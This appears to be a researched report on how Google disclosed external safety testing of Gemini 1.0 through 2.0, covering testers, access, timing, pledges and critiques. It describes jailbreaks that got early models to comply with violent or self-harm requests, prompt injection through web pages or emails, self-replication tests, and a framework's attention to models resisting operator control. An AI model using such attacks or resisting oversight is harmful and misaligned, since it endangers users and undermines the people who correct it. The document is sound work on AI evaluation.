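# External safety testing disclosed in Gemini technical reports and model cards, from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3

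## What external safety testing is and where Google reports it

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google has been releasing since December 2023. The models take in text, images, audio and video, and mostly answer in text. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, builds the models and tests them for potential harms, from hateful replies to help with building a weapon. Most of this testing happens inside the company. In external safety testing, people outside the company design and run the tests.

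In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Google researchers Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) described how Google DeepMind tested the first Gemini models. They explained that they want external testing because outsiders can check the company's results, judge whether its safeguards work and find risks that its own tests miss. They also wrote that outside testers need access to a model before its public release, computing time and help from engineers. Even an independent test therefore depends on what the developer provides and when.

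### How outsiders test a model

A structured evaluation is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a set method of scoring. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an outside evaluation in which testers gave the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, then sorted the replies with their own classifier. Testers can give the same set to the next model and compare the scores. But a fixed set finds only the problems its writers thought to test for, and it becomes less reliable over time because, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, test questions can end up in a later model's training data.

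Red teaming is looser. Testers act as adversaries and try to elicit harmful behaviour from the model, adapting to its replies. An outside evaluator did this with Gemini 3 Pro, using scenarios of chemical and biological misuse. Weidinger and colleagues note that researchers dispute what counts as red teaming for general-purpose AI. They adopt a broad definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google DeepMind helped to found, which covers any structured process of probing for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Even a fixed questionnaire could almost qualify under this definition, so readers learn little about what the testers did when a company reports only that it arranged "external red teaming".

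An uplift study measures how much a model helps people beyond what they could do without it, so it needs a comparison group. Panoplia Laboratories, for instance, ran a randomised trial of how much language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with physical laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. The comparison group had only the internet. Such trials are useful because, as Google DeepMind points out, laboratory work depends on tacit skill, so a model that does well on written questions may still be of little use to a beginner at the bench. However, the trials are slow, and when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it had only preliminary results from the Panoplia trial, which concerned the previous generation of Gemini.

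External testers' access to a model limits what they can learn about it. A tester with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer can, but cannot examine its training data or its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour). If the model refuses a request for a dangerous protocol, it is hard for such a tester to tell whether the safeguards worked or the model lacked the knowledge to answer. A developer can choose to help by supplying a version without some of the safeguards.

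### Testing that only sounds external

Google describes a good deal of internal testing that could be mistaken for external testing. Weidinger and colleagues separate development evaluations, which a model's builders run repeatedly to improve it, from assurance evaluations, which safety staff run before a release decision with prompts that the builders cannot see. The assurance evaluations, which they call "arm's-length", are separate from the model team, but Google still runs them. Similarly, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), "specialist teams who sit outside of the model development team" did the human red teaming, but those teams are also part of Google.

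Google's use of outside material can also make its own tests look external. To assess Gemini 3 Pro's hacking skills, Google used 50 challenges that it had developed with a third party. For biology, it used multiple-choice benchmarks from outside groups, including SecureBio's test of troubleshooting in virology. For AI research skills, it used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks from outside researchers, but left out two because they need an internet connection. None of this is external testing, because Google ran the model, interpreted the scores and chose the questions, including which RE-Bench tasks to leave out. Google's study of manipulation was not external testing either, although it had 610 online participants and approval from an ethics committee of outside academics.

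External safety testing in the strict sense takes place through Google DeepMind's External Safety Testing Program, an arrangement with a small set of independent groups. Google DeepMind chooses the groups for their expertise in a domain and their experience of evaluating models. It lists their methods as "structured evaluations, qualitative probing and unstructured red teaming". The groups decide how to test, but in the Gemini 3 Pro report Google summarises their findings in its own words.

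### Technical reports, model cards and FSF reports

Up to Gemini 2.5, Google gave its fullest account of external safety testing in the technical report, a long paper on a model family's design, performance and safety.

A model card is much shorter than a technical report and covers one model's uses, limits and safety results. Google revises its cards after publication, which makes them hard to cite. For example, a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card records that Google renamed the model it had first called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the old name, with a new date, to a later version. The same name could therefore refer to different models in copies of the card from different weeks.

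The third type, the FSF report, gives one model's results under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind's rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Google DeepMind says on its website that, in the newer documents, the safety reports give the full results and the model cards summarise them. These summaries can contain very little about external testing. The Gemini 3 Pro card has a table of verdicts in five risk domains and a link to the FSF report but doesn't mention external testers, while the FSF report has a passage on them for each domain.

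### What the Frontier Safety Framework asks of Google

The framework uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capability levels at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

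Google sets an alert threshold below the critical capability level (CCL) to try to notice a model before it reaches that level. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the threshold for cyberattacks by solving 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older set. It completed none of the 13 newer challenges, which simulate whole attacks, from end to end, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. Crossing a threshold obliges Google to assess how close the model is to the CCL and to prepare a response, with outside experts "as needed".

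Google has published four versions of the framework and rewritten some CCLs, so its findings for different models are not always comparable. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN risks. Gemini 3 Pro did not, but Google assessed it under a revised framework that it considered better calibrated to real-world harm.

The wording on outside parties has changed less. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind committed to involving external parties "where appropriate" and left for future work the question of how independent third parties might help assess risk. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, kept "where appropriate" and added that Google "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed their expertise for a further signal of how close a model was to a CCL. Its acknowledgements thank several organisations for their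 input, including the research groups Apollo Research and METR and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later that month. These organisations advised on the framework, but the acknowledgements are no evidence that any of them tested a Gemini model.

The current phrase, "where required or appropriate", dates from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September. "Required" presumably refers to law, since some governments had begun to regulate the developers of advanced models. In the same version, Google listed external evaluations among the things it reviews "as appropriate" and added that it may engage governments. The main changes that Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* were a CCL for harmful manipulation,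 more on models that might resist their operators' control, and a sharper process for assessing risk, but not more outside testing.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) uses the same phrase. It mainly adds a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Outside critics thought the update was an improvement, but objected in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The objection seems fair for outside testing, since none of the four versions commits Google to an outside test of any particular model, or to publishing the results of one. The closest provision, included since version 2.0, is an aim to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk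 to public safety.

### The pledges behind the expectation of disclosure

The expectation that Google will disclose outside tests comes mainly from two sets of voluntary pledges. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced the first, which seven companies had signed, Google among them. In the preamble to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies' duties include submitting their systems to external testing and making the results public. The numbered commitments are more guarded. Under the first, companies commit to internal and external red teaming and to "drawing on independent domain experts" for all major public releases in scope. They are to pay particular attention to these areas:

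- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of tool use, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

Under the sixth commitment, the companies agree to publish a report for each significant new release in scope. The report should include the results of adversarial testing and the safety evaluations they conducted, though they need to disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible. The commitments do not require the companies to name outside testers or to report those testers' results separately from their own. An Associated Press story that PBS ran the same day, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology.

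The scope was also narrow. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. A company could release a strong model that was less powerful than the leading ones and have no obligations under these clauses. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the White House changed the threshold in September 2023, when eight more companies signed, from the industry frontier to the most advanced model the company itself had produced.

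The second set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May 2024, four days after Google's first framework, though some press reports date the commitments to February 2024. AGORA's archived copy of the text (2024) lists Google among sixteen signatories. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France, and affirmed that they would follow current best practices, including external red teaming.

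Two of the eight numbered commitments directly concern outside testing. Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before deployment. They "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or the companies' home governments. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google this is the United States, so a British body such as UK AISI would have to qualify in some other way.

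Under Commitment VIII, companies are to explain "how, if at all," outside actors such as governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, whether their safety framework is adequate, and whether they keep to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company could satisfy VIII by stating that nobody outside had taken part, but not by staying silent. Critics later accused Google of breaking this pledge over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Commitment VII, on public transparency, has an exception for information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies should still share such details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

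Both sets of pledges leave a lot to the company, including how soon after a release it must report and how much it must tell about the testers. That leaves eight questions to put to each Gemini release:

1. Which version of the model did the testers have? Google DeepMind treats versions that stem mainly from the same foundational training run as one model, so it may report a result under the name of a release that the testers never used.
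2. When did they test it, relative to the release? Only findings that arrive beforehand can delay a launch.
3. Which risk domains did they cover?
4. Who were they? Google might name an organisation, or give only a type, such as a government body, a company or an academic group.
5. How did Google choose them, and who paid?
6. What access did they have, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on?
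7. What did they find?
8. What did Google do with the findings? It might change the model, add a safeguard, or simply record that the outside results agreed with its own.

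## Gemini 1.0: the first account of outside testing, December 2023 to 2024

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra, the largest; Pro, a general-purpose model; and Nano, which is small enough to run on a phone. Google's *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) said that Pro would power the company's chatbot Bard from that day and that Nano would run on the Pixel 8 Pro. Outside developers could use Pro from 13 December. Google held Ultra back until early 2024 to finish its safety checks, "including red-teaming by trusted external parties".

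### Two versions of one report

The technical report that Google published that month has one short paragraph on outside testing. Google wrote that "partners outside of Google" were testing its models to find blind spots, on a range of issues that included the areas in the White House commitments. These partners designed their own tests, which mixed structured evaluations with unstructured red teaming, and reported to Google DeepMind "periodically". Google did not specify which of the three model sizes they had tested or whether they had finished. It promised more detail in a later report.

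Google later rewrote the safety chapter of the same report and added two passages on outside testing, one about Ultra and one about Gemini Advanced, the version of Google's chatbot that gave the public access to Ultra. Google probably wrote the new text in February or March 2024. The text can hardly be older than February, when Google dropped the name Bard (Hsiao, 2024), and it describes a paper detailing Google's own dangerous-capability tests, published in March, as "upcoming". Readers had only the December paragraph when Pro came out, and this may still have been true when Ultra did.

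The table sets both versions against the eight questions.

| Question | December 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | "Our models" | A December 2023 checkpoint of Gemini API Ultra |
| Timing | No dates | "A number of weeks", without a start or end date |
| Risk domains | A range of issues, including those in the White House commitments | Autonomous replication, CBRN, cyber and societal risks |
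| Testers | "Partners outside of Google" | "A small set of independent external groups" |
| Selection and payment | No information | Chosen for expertise; no information on payment |
| Access | No information | Black-box, mostly with safety filters on |
| Findings | None | None |
| Google's response | No information | No information |

Google also changed who receives the results. The outside groups reported to "the Google DeepMind team" in the December text and to "the internal team and governance groups" in the later one. The findings therefore also reach people who help oversee the model, but Google does not explain what those people can do with them.

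### Who tested Ultra, and for which risks

Google began working with the external groups in 2023. It doesn't name them or give their number, and it doesn't indicate whether they were companies, universities, charities or government bodies. It chose them for their expertise in areas that it took partly from the White House commitments. Its other sources were President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. Google lists these areas:

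- autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help
- CBRN risks
- cyber capabilities and cyber security
- societal risks

Google divides the last of these categories into representational and distributional harms, neutrality and factuality, and robustness and information hazards. Representational harms include demeaning stereotypes of a group. Distributional harms arise when a system works better for some groups than for others. Robustness concerns whether a model still behaves well when someone rewords or distorts the input. An information hazard is true information that can cause harm.

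The list closely follows the White House commitments but has no separate entry for tool use or persuasion. Some of the groups may have covered these subjects under other headings, and Google ran its own tests of whether the models could persuade or deceive people.

Google lists the outside groups' areas of expertise rather than the tests they ran. The list suggests that at least one group tested Ultra in each area, but Google doesn't confirm this or say how much work went into each one. Any CBRN testing, for example, could have been a month of work by a team of biologists or an afternoon of questions from one consultant.

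Google says more about the groups' independence. It gave each group guidance on scope, and the groups then designed their own methods, wrote their own prompts and drafted their reports "independently of Google". Google staff who had tested Gemini were available to advise them. This seems reasonable, since outsiders with only a few weeks could waste much of that time learning how the model works. But independently written reports are of limited use to the public if only the developer reads them, and Google published none of them with its own report.

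### What the testers could do with the model

The testers had black-box access to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development. Some sent it prompts in large batches through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, and others used a chat window, depending on the test. Batches suit structured evaluations and a chat window red teaming.

They could also change some of the settings that control how the model picks its words. Temperature controls how random each choice is. Top-k limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely next words or word fragments, and top-p limits it to the smallest set whose probabilities reach a given total. These settings are useful in safety testing because a model may refuse a dangerous request nine times and answer it on the tenth, which a tester who tries only once at a low temperature will probably miss.

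The checkpoint had safety fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. It also had safety filters, which are separate from the model and block harmful content. Groups that worked through Vertex AI could turn some filters down or off. They could not remove the fine-tuning, which is part of the model, and Google did not give them the pre-trained model from before fine-tuning.

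Google wanted most of the testing done with the filters on, so that testers would see roughly what an ordinary user sees. This makes sense for societal risks, such as stereotypes or false claims, because what users encounter depends on the whole system, filters included.

For CBRN risks and autonomous replication, the choice is harder to defend, because the main question is what the model could do for a determined person who gets past its safeguards. Google's own red team considered attackers ranging from a low-skilled person with several hours to spare to people able to fine-tune the model, who could in principle train away some of its safety behaviour. Google doesn't mention fine-tuning as part of the outside groups' access, so their tests were better suited to judging the safeguards than to finding the upper limit of what Ultra could do.

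### A December checkpoint and a February release

Google released Pro and Nano on 6 December. The outside groups spent weeks testing a checkpoint from December, which could have existed for at most five days by then, so their results came too late to affect the launch, even if they had some bearing on the two smaller models. Google had started working with the groups earlier in 2023, so there may have been an earlier round of tests, but Google doesn't describe one. It reports no outside tests of Pro or Nano.

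Google probably broke no pledge by leaving them out, since the White House commitments cover only models stronger than the leading ones of July 2023, and Google compared Pro mainly with the older and weaker GPT-3.5. But Pro was the model most people used first. Google offered it through Bard in English in more than 170 countries and territories while Ultra was still in testing.

Ultra reached the public on 8 February 2024, when Pichai (2024) announced Gemini Advanced. That was five and a half to ten weeks after Google saved the checkpoint, depending on the day in December. The outside groups could have finished in that time, and Google could have acted on their findings, but it is unclear whether the findings arrived before the launch because Google gives no date for the end of the testing or for any of the reports.

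The groups also may not have tested the version of Ultra that Google released. When Pichai and Hassabis announced the external red teaming, they said Google was still refining Ultra with fine-tuning and human feedback. Such changes can make a model safer by fixing problems found in testing, but they can also introduce faults that the testers had no chance to see.

The tested model also differed from the one in the chatbot. Google trained one variant of its models for its own apps and another for developers, who use it through an application programming interface (API). The outside groups tested the API variant of Ultra, but the public first used Ultra in Gemini Advanced, one of those apps. Google describes the tested checkpoint as "production-ready", and the two variants share their pre-training, so many findings would presumably carry over. Findings about refusals are the least certain to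 carry over, because refusals depend heavily on the later stages of training and on the filters around the model.

### The missing findings

Google does not report any findings from the external groups. It gives no scores or examples, and does not say whether the outside results generally agreed with its own. Although it gives "areas for improvement" as the purpose of the work, it does not describe any changes it made to Ultra as a result.

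Some secrecy would be understandable for CBRN and cyber risks, where a detailed finding could help someone do harm, but that excuse is weaker for neutrality or factuality. Google also summarised its own dangerous-capability tests in the same chapter, including those on CBRN risks, so it evidently thought it could safely discuss such results in outline. It could have included a similar sentence or two on each external domain.

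The closest thing to an outside finding comes from Google's red teaming. Google first describes this as the work of "specialist internal teams", but later in the chapter says it combined in-house expertise with external experts to simulate attacks. The exercises showed that simple jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, could get early versions of the model to go along with requests involving violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google reports that it reduced the problem in later versions.

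This account describes a weakness and a response to it, as one would want the external groups' accounts to do. But Google ran the exercise, and readers can't tell whether its own staff or the outsiders found the jailbreaks. In the later text, Google promised to publish "key findings" from its internal and external evaluations in future reports.

### Outside testing of Gemini Advanced

Google tested the chatbot separately from the model. Before the launch, Google had promised a "trusted tester program" for Bard Advanced, later renamed Gemini Advanced, in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*. The first of the three kinds of outside testing described in the rewritten report may be that programme under another name.

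The Priority User Program collected feedback from 120 people, whom Google describes as "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders". They commented while using the ordinary chat interface, and Google interviewed them in depth where possible. Google asked about safety and the chatbot's persona, but also about how well the product worked, how it handled coding and instructions, and whether its answers were accurate. Another 50 power users, recruited through an outside vendor, tested the product "across a range of areas", but Google gives no further detail.

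Feedback of this kind can be valuable because heavy users will notice if a chatbot insults them, invents facts or lectures them over a harmless question. They may notice these problems in situations that a safety team would never think to set up. But their comments describe their experience of using the model, and a test for dangerous capabilities has to establish what someone trying to do harm could achieve with it.

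Testing for biological risk takes different testers and a different method. An influencer can't tell whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work, while a microbiologist might. Enthusiastic users also have no particular reason to spend days trying to extract such instructions, and they use the product with all its filters in place. If none of the 170 people reported a biological risk, that would be very weak evidence that there was none.

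The third kind of testing was closer to red teaming. Google recruited testers with security backgrounds through a partner agency, but it doesn't name the agency or say how many testers took part. The testers tried to jailbreak the chatbot and looked for security failures in its user interface. They also tried prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model instructions that make it do something unauthorised. The attacker can hide the instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

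These expert testers tried to make the product fail, but their work mostly concerned attacks on Gemini Advanced. A test of offensive cyber capability examines whether the model can help someone attack other systems, and a chatbot can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. As with Ultra, Google reports no separate findings from any of the three groups.

The outside testing was small compared with Google's testing of the product by its own employees. Google had 164 staff from 24 countries look for faults, and they submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. It also gave the chatbot to tens of thousands of other employees, who produced about 100,000 queries or conversations in the first 14 hours. Google reports no comparable figures for the outside testing.

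### The British government's access to Ultra

Google does not mention a government as a tester in either version of the report, though Hassabis had been more open with the press. The Guardian article *Google releases new AI model with claim it can outperform ChatGPT* (Milmo, 2023) reported that Google was discussing tests of Ultra with UK AISI, then about a month old. "We're discussing with them how we want them to do that," Hassabis said. The tests were meant for the most advanced models, so they would not include Pro or Nano. Hassabis also said that Google would share the results of Ultra's external red teaming with the US government, in line with Biden's executive order.

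Two months later, the British talks had apparently led to model access. On 7 February 2024, the day before Ultra's release, The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models* cited the Financial Times as reporting that UK AISI had begun to test existing models and had access to unreleased ones like Ultra. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* also names Ultra, but it covers the same story, so it adds little independent support.

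The British government confirmed the testing only in general terms. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that testing was "already under way, working closely with developers", but did not name any model in the quoted statement (Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). The government expected companies to act before launch on any risks the institute found, though they had no legal duty to do so. The companies were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault.

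Politico also reported that spring that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given UK AISI access to a model before release, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not done so. The newsletter's summary does not name the Google model, but it could have been Ultra.

Readers of the newsletter then disputed whether the companies had ever promised such access. One pointed out that nobody had published the text of an agreement, and thought there had probably been a verbal one. The same reader quoted a press report that the companies, including Google, had agreed to "deepen" the access they had already given to the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. If the report is accurate, British officials may have had some access to Google's models before December 2023.

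UK AISI could probably use Ultra before the public could, although the only evidence naming the model is one newspaper's reporting. Google's description of its "independent external groups" is loose enough to include the institute. The groups could also all have been private organisations, with the institute working under a separate arrangement that Google left out of the report.

The institute's first published results do not show whether it tested a Gemini model. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, describes tests of five publicly available models in April 2024, about two months after Ultra's release. The tests covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomous systems, which overlap with the areas on Google's list. But the institute called the models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, and according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety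 results* (2024), it disclosed only that they came from "major labs".

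## Gemini 1.5 and 2.0: testers described by type, February 2024 to early 2025

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, the same month Ultra reached the public. Google rated the new model above Ultra, even though 1.5 Pro was smaller and cheaper to run. The model also had a much longer context window, the amount of text, audio or video a model can take in at once. In May, Google published an updated technical report on the 1.5 models with a section on external safety testing.

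This account of that section is second-hand. Zach Stein-Perlman quoted much of the section in a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), a post Stein-Perlman had written on the discussion forum LessWrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the results in *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024).

### Who tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, and how

The outside groups had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint of 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", the same vague phrase Google had used for Ultra. They could prompt the model through a chat interface or an API. Google gave societal, cyber and CBRN risks as examples of their expertise. It did not mention autonomous replication, which it had listed for Ultra, but the groups may also have had expertise in areas it did not name.

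Google did not name the groups, but it disclosed that they included academic, civil society and commercial organisations. It had not disclosed even the types of group for Ultra. These types are too broad for a reader to judge much about the groups' competence, since "civil society" could mean a biosecurity institute or a group that campaigns against online hate.

Google also disclosed that it had paid the groups for their time, but not how much it paid or whether they were free to publish. A small charity could hardly spare staff for weeks without payment, but a group that hopes to be hired again has some reason not to embarrass the company.

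Some groups worked on the tests full-time and others for one to three days a week. If the testing lasted a month, each person would have worked between four and twenty days. Google didn't say how many people took part.

As with Ultra, the groups designed their own methods. Some did red teaming by hand and described what they found, while others built automated tests and reported scores. They checked in regularly with Google's internal teams, who gave them feedback on what to examine next. For Ultra, Google had said only that its staff were available to advise. The closer contact probably saved the testers time, but it also gave Google some influence over what they tested.

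The biggest practical change was that the groups testing 1.5 Pro could turn the safety filters down or off. With Ultra, only some groups could do this, and only for some filters. The testers of 1.5 Pro could therefore see responses closer to what the model would produce without filters. However, the version they tested still had safety fine-tuning, and they could not fine-tune it themselves.

### What the testers found

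According to Mowshowitz's summary, the testers complained about various "representation harms", found nothing important on CBRN risks, and saw some gains in cyber capability. The summary is unclear about whether the testers or Google judged those gains marginal.

The testers who complained about representation may have meant stereotyping, answers of different quality for different demographic groups, or both. Mowshowitz takes the term to mean the difference in quality, which is closer to what Google had called distributional harm in its report on Gemini 1.0.

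These were the first findings from the external groups that Google had published. Google had promised in the rewritten Gemini 1.0 report to share "key findings" in future, and it now did so in outline. It also explained part of how the results were handled. The groups wrote their own reports, and Google DeepMind then rated the severity of each finding. This is reasonable, because Google needs a common scale to compare the work of groups with different methods, but it means that a verdict of "nothing important" may partly reflect Google's judgment as well as the testers'.

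The outside results on cyber and CBRN risks fit with Google's internal tests, which found nothing worrying in either domain. Google's staff saw a clearer change in self-proliferation (autonomous replication). *The Gemini 1.5 Report* says that 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the intermediate steps in these tests, substantially more than earlier models, although it completed no task from end to end. Neither discussion includes an outside result on self-proliferation or on very long inputs, the feature that most set the model apart from its rivals.

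The findings also went out of date quickly, because Google was updating 1.5 Pro every few months. By May it described the current version as substantially better than the February one, so the outside results in the May report covered a version Google had already replaced. A marginal gain in cyber capability in February is weak evidence about the May version, and weaker still about 1.5 Pro 002, a later version that Google used as a baseline for Gemini 2.0. Mowshowitz asked how often Google should repeat its safety tests if it kept changing the model, and thought the three-month interval in the new Frontier Safety Framework was reasonable for now.

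The timing of the testing relative to launch is less of a concern than it was for Gemini 1.0. Google first offered 1.5 Pro to a limited group of developers and business customers and opened it more widely in the spring, so the testing groups could have finished before most people had access, though no date confirms this.

Mowshowitz thought the testing was robust for a model about as capable as its competitors, whose risks people already understood fairly well. His doubts were about more capable models.

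### The charge that companies made little use of outside evaluators

Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, was less satisfied, arguing in a post on 24 May 2024 that the leading AI companies should have outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and that hardly any did. METR, the best-known independent evaluator, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access to new models since.

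The argument is that a failed attempt to misuse a model is stronger evidence of safety when the evaluator has more access. If an evaluator with the same access as an ordinary user cannot get a model to help with a bioweapon, a more skilled or patient user might still succeed. The failure is much stronger evidence that users will fail too if the evaluator can fine-tune a version without safety filters or safety training. Evaluators need even more access to judge what would happen if someone stole the weights, because a thief could change the model at will.

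In Stein-Perlman's comparison, Google DeepMind was the only company that seemed to have recently given an independent evaluator, UK AISI, access to a model before its release. Stein-Perlman called that access minimal and criticised Google for allowing no fine-tuning and publishing no results. For both OpenAI and Anthropic, the entry on current outside testing before release was "currently nothing".

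The last point was already out of date, because the post covered only Ultra and missed the new section on 1.5 Pro, which a commenter pointed out. Stein-Perlman replied "Yay DeepMind!", apologised and corrected the post, crediting Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, with spotting the error. This exchange is the closest thing on record to a reply from Google.

The corrected version of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* credits Google for sharing high-level results from 1.5 Pro and for letting testers work without filters. It still criticizes the access testers were given, and that criticism seems right for the same reasons as with Ultra. Stein-Perlman suggested that, for each safeguard, a company should either switch it off for testers or argue publicly that users can't get around it. Google switched off the filters on 1.5 Pro but, as far as the two discussions show,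 did neither for the fine-tuning.

Stein-Perlman also argued that external red teaming, which the companies had promised the White House, is no substitute for external evaluation. In red teaming, a few experts might each spend about ten hours trying things out, whereas an evaluation team brings standardised, partly automated tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop. The work on 1.5 Pro falls between the two. One person working full-time for four weeks would put in about 160 hours, and some groups did build automated tests, but a test built in that time would be much smaller than the kind Stein-Perlman had in mind. Groups could have brought tests they had developed earlier, which would make the comparison more favourable to Google.

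Commenters on the post disagreed about why companies used so few outside testers. One had asked an employee of a leading AI company, who replied that external evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at finding out what its models could do. The commenter did not name the company, so the remark can't be attributed to Google. The employee may well be right, since a developer's staff know the model and can fine-tune it. But part of that advantage exists because companies limit outsiders' access, and a company's skill at testing its own model doesn't make its conclusions independent.

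Another commenter, who had first-hand knowledge of METR's work with Anthropic, blamed the difficulties there on frequent staff changes and a deployment system that Anthropic was rebuilding at the time. The commenter wrote that once a company has the system in place, giving an evaluator access takes little more than a click.

### Whether UK AISI tested 1.5 Pro

According to Stein-Perlman's corrected post, the groups that tested Ultra and 1.5 Pro "apparently" included UK AISI. This is hard to reconcile with Google's list of tester types, which doesn't include a government body. The list may be incomplete, since Google wrote that the groups "included" the three types. Alternatively, UK AISI may have worked under a separate arrangement or tested only Ultra.

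In May 2024 AISI wrote that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, and that the Chancellor had announced this in the Budget at the start of the year. The date would fit Ultra or an early version of 1.5 Pro, but AISI named neither the model nor the company.

METR and SecureBio were probably not among the testers. METR said on its website that it did not yet have formal arrangements for access to new models. A member of SecureBio, whose virology test Google later used, commented under the post that SecureBio would like to test models for biological risk before release, which suggests it was not yet doing so for Google.

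### The grades of December 2024

By the end of the year, Google no longer stood out for its work with outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven academics and non-profit leaders grade six AI companies on 42 indicators, including external safety testing before deployment. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), published on 11 December, gave Google DeepMind a C for risk assessment and a D+ overall, second to Anthropic. The reviewers also praised Anthropic for its work with national AI safety institutes. They wanted third parties to check every company's risk assessments and whether it kept to its safety framework.

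The C for risk assessment covered six indicators, including uplift trials and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), so it is not a grade for outside testing alone. The panel also had little new information, because Google DeepMind had answered the institute's survey only by pointing to material it had already published.

### Gemini 2.0: an unmentioned test

Google introduced Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, in the same month. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 model family expands with Flash-Lite and Pro* reports that Google made Flash generally available early the next year, when it also launched a preview of the cheaper Flash-Lite and an experimental version of 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Pro* dates Pro's release to 5 February 2025.

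Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), published about ten weeks later on 15 April, lists automated tests, human red teaming by "specialist teams", assurance evaluations and evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework. It mentions no outside testers. The list begins with "included but were not limited to", so the omission does not strictly rule them out, but the only partners mentioned are internal safety, security and responsibility teams.

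Google reported few results of any kind in the card. Flash broke Google's content rules slightly less often than 1.5 Pro 002 in text and slightly more often when responding to images. Google included no results from the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations. It promised fuller information in one technical report per model family and in regular reports on dangerous capabilities.

Google published no model card for 2.0 Pro. The list in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Flash-Lite card 10 April 2025 and explains in a footnote that Google released 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model. That is a poor reason to publish nothing about safety, because people outside the company could use the model and its experimental status did not make it any less capable.

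In its Gemini 2.5 technical report, published in June 2025, four months after the release of 2.0 Pro, Google disclosed that outside groups had tested 2.0 Pro, including an early version. They had not tested the Flash models, because Google reserved external testing for its most capable models. Google named 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro as the only models tested, so Flash-Lite had not been tested externally either.

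Google gave no separate external testing findings for 2.0 Pro. It described the access, methods and results for 2.5 Pro, but that doesn't show that the same groups tested 2.0 Pro under the same conditions. Google's summary of the external cyber tests of 2.5 Pro compared it with 1.5 Pro, not 2.0. Google did report some internal results for 2.0, including that users could already get much of the CBRN material in 2.5 Pro's answers from 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt, and external findings on this would have been useful in February 2025.

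The table answers the eight questions for both families.

| Question | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | A February 2024 checkpoint of the 1.5 Pro API model | 2.0 Pro, including an early version; not Flash or Flash-Lite |
| Timing | "A number of weeks", without a start or end date | No dates |
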